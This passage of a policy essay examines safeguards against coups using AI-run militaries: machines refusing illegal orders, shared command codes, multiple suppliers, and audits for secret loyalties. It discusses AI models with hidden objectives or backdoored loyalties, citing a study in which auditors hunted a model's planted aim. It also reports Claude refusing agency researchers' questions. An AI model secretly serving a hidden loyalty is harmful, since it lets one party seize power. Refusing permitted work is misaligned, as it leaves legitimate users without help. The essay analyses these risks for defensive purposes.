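But robots that judged legality would have faced a harder decision two hours earlier. The constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable national emergency, and Yoon claimed there was one. To refuse his first orders, the robots would have had to conclude that he was wrong or lying, although a president may have intelligence that nobody else has seen. If there had been a real attack, refusing would have left an elected president defenceless.

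Courts and presidents can also give opposite orders. In June 2009 the Supreme Court of Honduras ordered the arrest of President Manuel Zelaya, who was going ahead with a poll on rewriting the constitution even though judges had forbidden the poll. Soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica, although the court had not ordered them to remove him from the country. The UN General Assembly condemned his removal as a coup. A robot army would have arrested Zelaya if it put court orders first, or protected him if it put the president first. Whoever had set the machines' priorities, perhaps years earlier, would have decided who governed Honduras.

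Any rule for how military machines handle disputed orders has a drawback. A machine that never refuses an order can be used in a coup, while one that refuses orders it judges illegal takes some power away from elected leaders and may judge wrongly. Human soldiers can judge wrongly too, but they don't all reach the same conclusion at once, as identical machines might.

Machines that checked every order would also make many mistakes. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders a year, its machines wrongly refuse one lawful order in 1,000, and someone attempts a coup once in 20 years. The machines would refuse 200 lawful orders for every coup they could stop. By the time of the coup attempt, officers would be used to overriding the machines, and the plotter could do the same.

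A narrower rule would work better. The machines might check legality only when they were ordered to use force at home against a legislature, a court or a crowd. Such orders are harder to judge, so suppose the machines got one in 20 wrong. With ten such orders a year, they would make ten mistakes in 20 years. An even simpler rule would be that the machines may never stop legislators from meeting. Human police would then have to deal with any armed attackers who got into parliament.

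Even then, refusal might not be enough, since a plotter can win if some machines obey him and the rest stand idle. Machines that fought him would be a better defence, but they would have to decide for themselves who the lawful president was.

### "Many hands"

Anthropic has written the idea of refusal into its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. The version published in January 2026 reflects the same worry as the argument about robot armies, that people seizing power might no longer need others to cooperate. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request.

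Under its constitution, Claude is supposed to consider whether a use of power is legitimate as well as whether it is legal. The criteria include whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still hold the person in power to account, and whether that person is acting openly. This could lead Claude to refuse to help a ruler who had changed the law first, but it leaves more to the model's judgment than a legal rule would. Claude may decline to take part, but it is not supposed to deceive its overseers or sabotage their work.

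Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also revise the document and retrain the model, so colleagues would be a bigger obstacle than Claude to a plotter inside the company.

Human workers are a safeguard partly because they decide separately. If forty technicians each have an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 55 per cent. With forty copies of one model that always decide alike, it is still 2 per cent. Copies that refused very reliably would be a better safeguard than forty unreliable people, but a method that got one copy to help would work on all of them.

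### Anthropic against the Pentagon

An AI supplier's refusals have already led to a court case with the American government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

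Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and that the law was meant for suppliers who might secretly harm the country. The Pentagon says the law already limits what it may do and a company shouldn't add its own limits. It also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

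Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her ruling still stands. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority said the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

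On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

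Both sides' fears are reasonable. A company that could decide which operations an army may carry out would have a veto over an elected government, and a dishonest company could use its access to the army's systems to build in a secret loyalty. But under terms that allow "any lawful use", the ministry decides what is lawful, at least until a court rules, and the ministry may itself support an abuse of power. In South Korea, the defence minister himself proposed martial law to the president.

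Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier that builds in refusals the Pentagon hasn't accepted can lose its contracts, even if it is honest about them. Law-following AI will therefore probably reach the American military only if the government asks for it. The government could ask under Trump's memorandum, which requires military AI to operate in accordance with the law. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly go against its policies.

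Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance would not have stopped most coups. A president could comply with the warfare ban by having loyal officers approve each strike. The surveillance ban is more useful because it would make it harder for him to find and arrest his opponents.

### Sharing command

Armies already require two people for some dangerous decisions. In an American missile silo, two officers must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. This protects against a rogue officer, but a rogue president can still order a launch by himself. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary during Richard Nixon's last days in office, later said he had told commanders to check any unusual White House order with him. He had no authority to overrule the president, so this safeguard depended on an official exceeding his powers.

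Command codes for a robot army could be shared more formally. Suppose a president holds one code and wants to stage a coup, and each of the other holders has a 20 per cent chance of joining him. For a lawful order, each has a 95 per cent chance of being available and agreeing. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Codes required | President gets enough for a coup | Lawful order goes through |
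|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 36% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 4% | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.7% | 98.6% |

Requiring four codes out of five is better on both counts than requiring all three. But if the president had appointed the other four holders and each had an 80 per cent chance of joining him, he would get enough codes 82 per cent of the time. Who holds the codes therefore matters more than how many there are. A chief justice, a speaker of parliament and an opposition leader would be harder for him to control than four of his own ministers.

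This rule would be dangerous in a war, because an enemy who killed two of the five could stop the army from acting. A state could limit the rule to operations at home, where a delay of a few hours usually matters less. In the United States, the president would challenge a law that gave the speaker a veto over his orders, because the constitution makes him commander-in-chief.

### How much force may one person direct?

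Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the limit would have to be low. If each person could direct at most 2 per cent of the force, an army would need at least 50 commanders, none of whom could give orders to the others' machines. But somebody has to coordinate them in a war, and in most countries the head of state commands them all. The limit could stop a general, but it would restrain a head of state only if he also had to share his command.

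The National Guard shows how dividing control of troops between state and federal governments can fail. State governors normally command the Guard, but the president can take control of it, as Trump did in California in June 2025 over the governor's objections.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which brings the Pentagon's autonomous forces closer together. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* says the command will build and provide robots and autonomous systems for the rest of the military, so its head might not command them in battle. But control of their software can matter as much as command, so a sensible limit on any one person's power over these machines would cover both.

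Congress could still shape the new command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon has until October 2027 to prepare for the command. The president may create it under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with a separate budget.

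### Suppliers and auditors

Buying from several independent suppliers would stop any one company from controlling the whole army. Trump's memorandum also calls for AI from multiple vendors, mainly so that the military doesn't depend on just one. But more suppliers mean more chances for someone to build a secret loyalty into the AI.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having compromised the machines it builds. With a single supplier, that is also the chance that the whole army is compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance of that falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the army is compromised rises to 14 per cent. A third could be enough for a coup if the other machines did nothing, so using several suppliers works only if other machines, or people, would resist. The suppliers must also be independent, which they would not be if all three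 built their weapons around the same AI model.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable military AI or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a good defence against a supplier who wants to seize the army, but it would also prevent a supplier from switching off the machines if a president used them against parliament.

Auditors can look for secret loyalties before the machines enter service. Forethought wants them to examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the training data and the model's inner workings found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there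 was something to look for, and nobody was trying to mislead them about the training.

A military auditor would therefore need nearly as much access as the developer, which makes him another person who could steal the system or tamper with it. He would also have to work fast, because drones in Ukraine need software and hardware changes every six to 12 weeks. An audit that took three months would always approve an outdated version. The army could use audited software at home and newer software at the front, as long as nobody could bring the front-line machines home without another audit.

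### Rules that a leader can switch off

Many safeguards depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including that one. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that a rule is not a rule if it includes a way to turn it off.

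Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on his way to power. It thinks some are harder to remove because no one person controls them, such as legislative oversight or limits that a supplier enforces in its software. The Anthropic dispute weakens the second example, since the government responded to the company's limits by excluding it as a supplier. Forethought also argues that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. If so, even a removable rule could help, because a leader would have to plan to remove it before he had any prospect of success.

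### Keeping some soldiers

A country could also keep human units in jobs where refusing orders would take effect quickly, such as guarding parliament, running the communications network and handing out ammunition for any operation at home. These units would not have to defeat the robots in battle. If they refused to hand out ammunition, robots with none stored would soon be unable to fire. Keeping humans only as mechanics and factory workers would be much less useful, because the machines could run for weeks or months without them.

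In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts using federal soldiers as police, but the president can bypass it by invoking the Insurrection Act. A stricter law could require armed robots operating inside the country to be under human crews from several units.

Human guards could stage a coup of their own, as Madagascar's soldiers did in 2025, and a ruler could fill their ranks with his supporters. A country could reduce both risks by choosing some guards by lottery for short terms, so that they had little time to form a faction and no ruler could pick them. These guards would be less skilled than professionals, but guarding an ammunition store requires less skill than fighting a war.

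Budget cuts are a less visible threat. If a government saved money by cutting the human units by 10 per cent a year, about a third would remain after ten years, and no single cut would look like preparation for a coup. Legislatures can set a minimum size for these units, as Congress already does for the American armed services. A president with enough votes could lower the minimum, but he would have to do so publicly, and the soldiers he wanted to dismiss would still hold the ammunition at that point.
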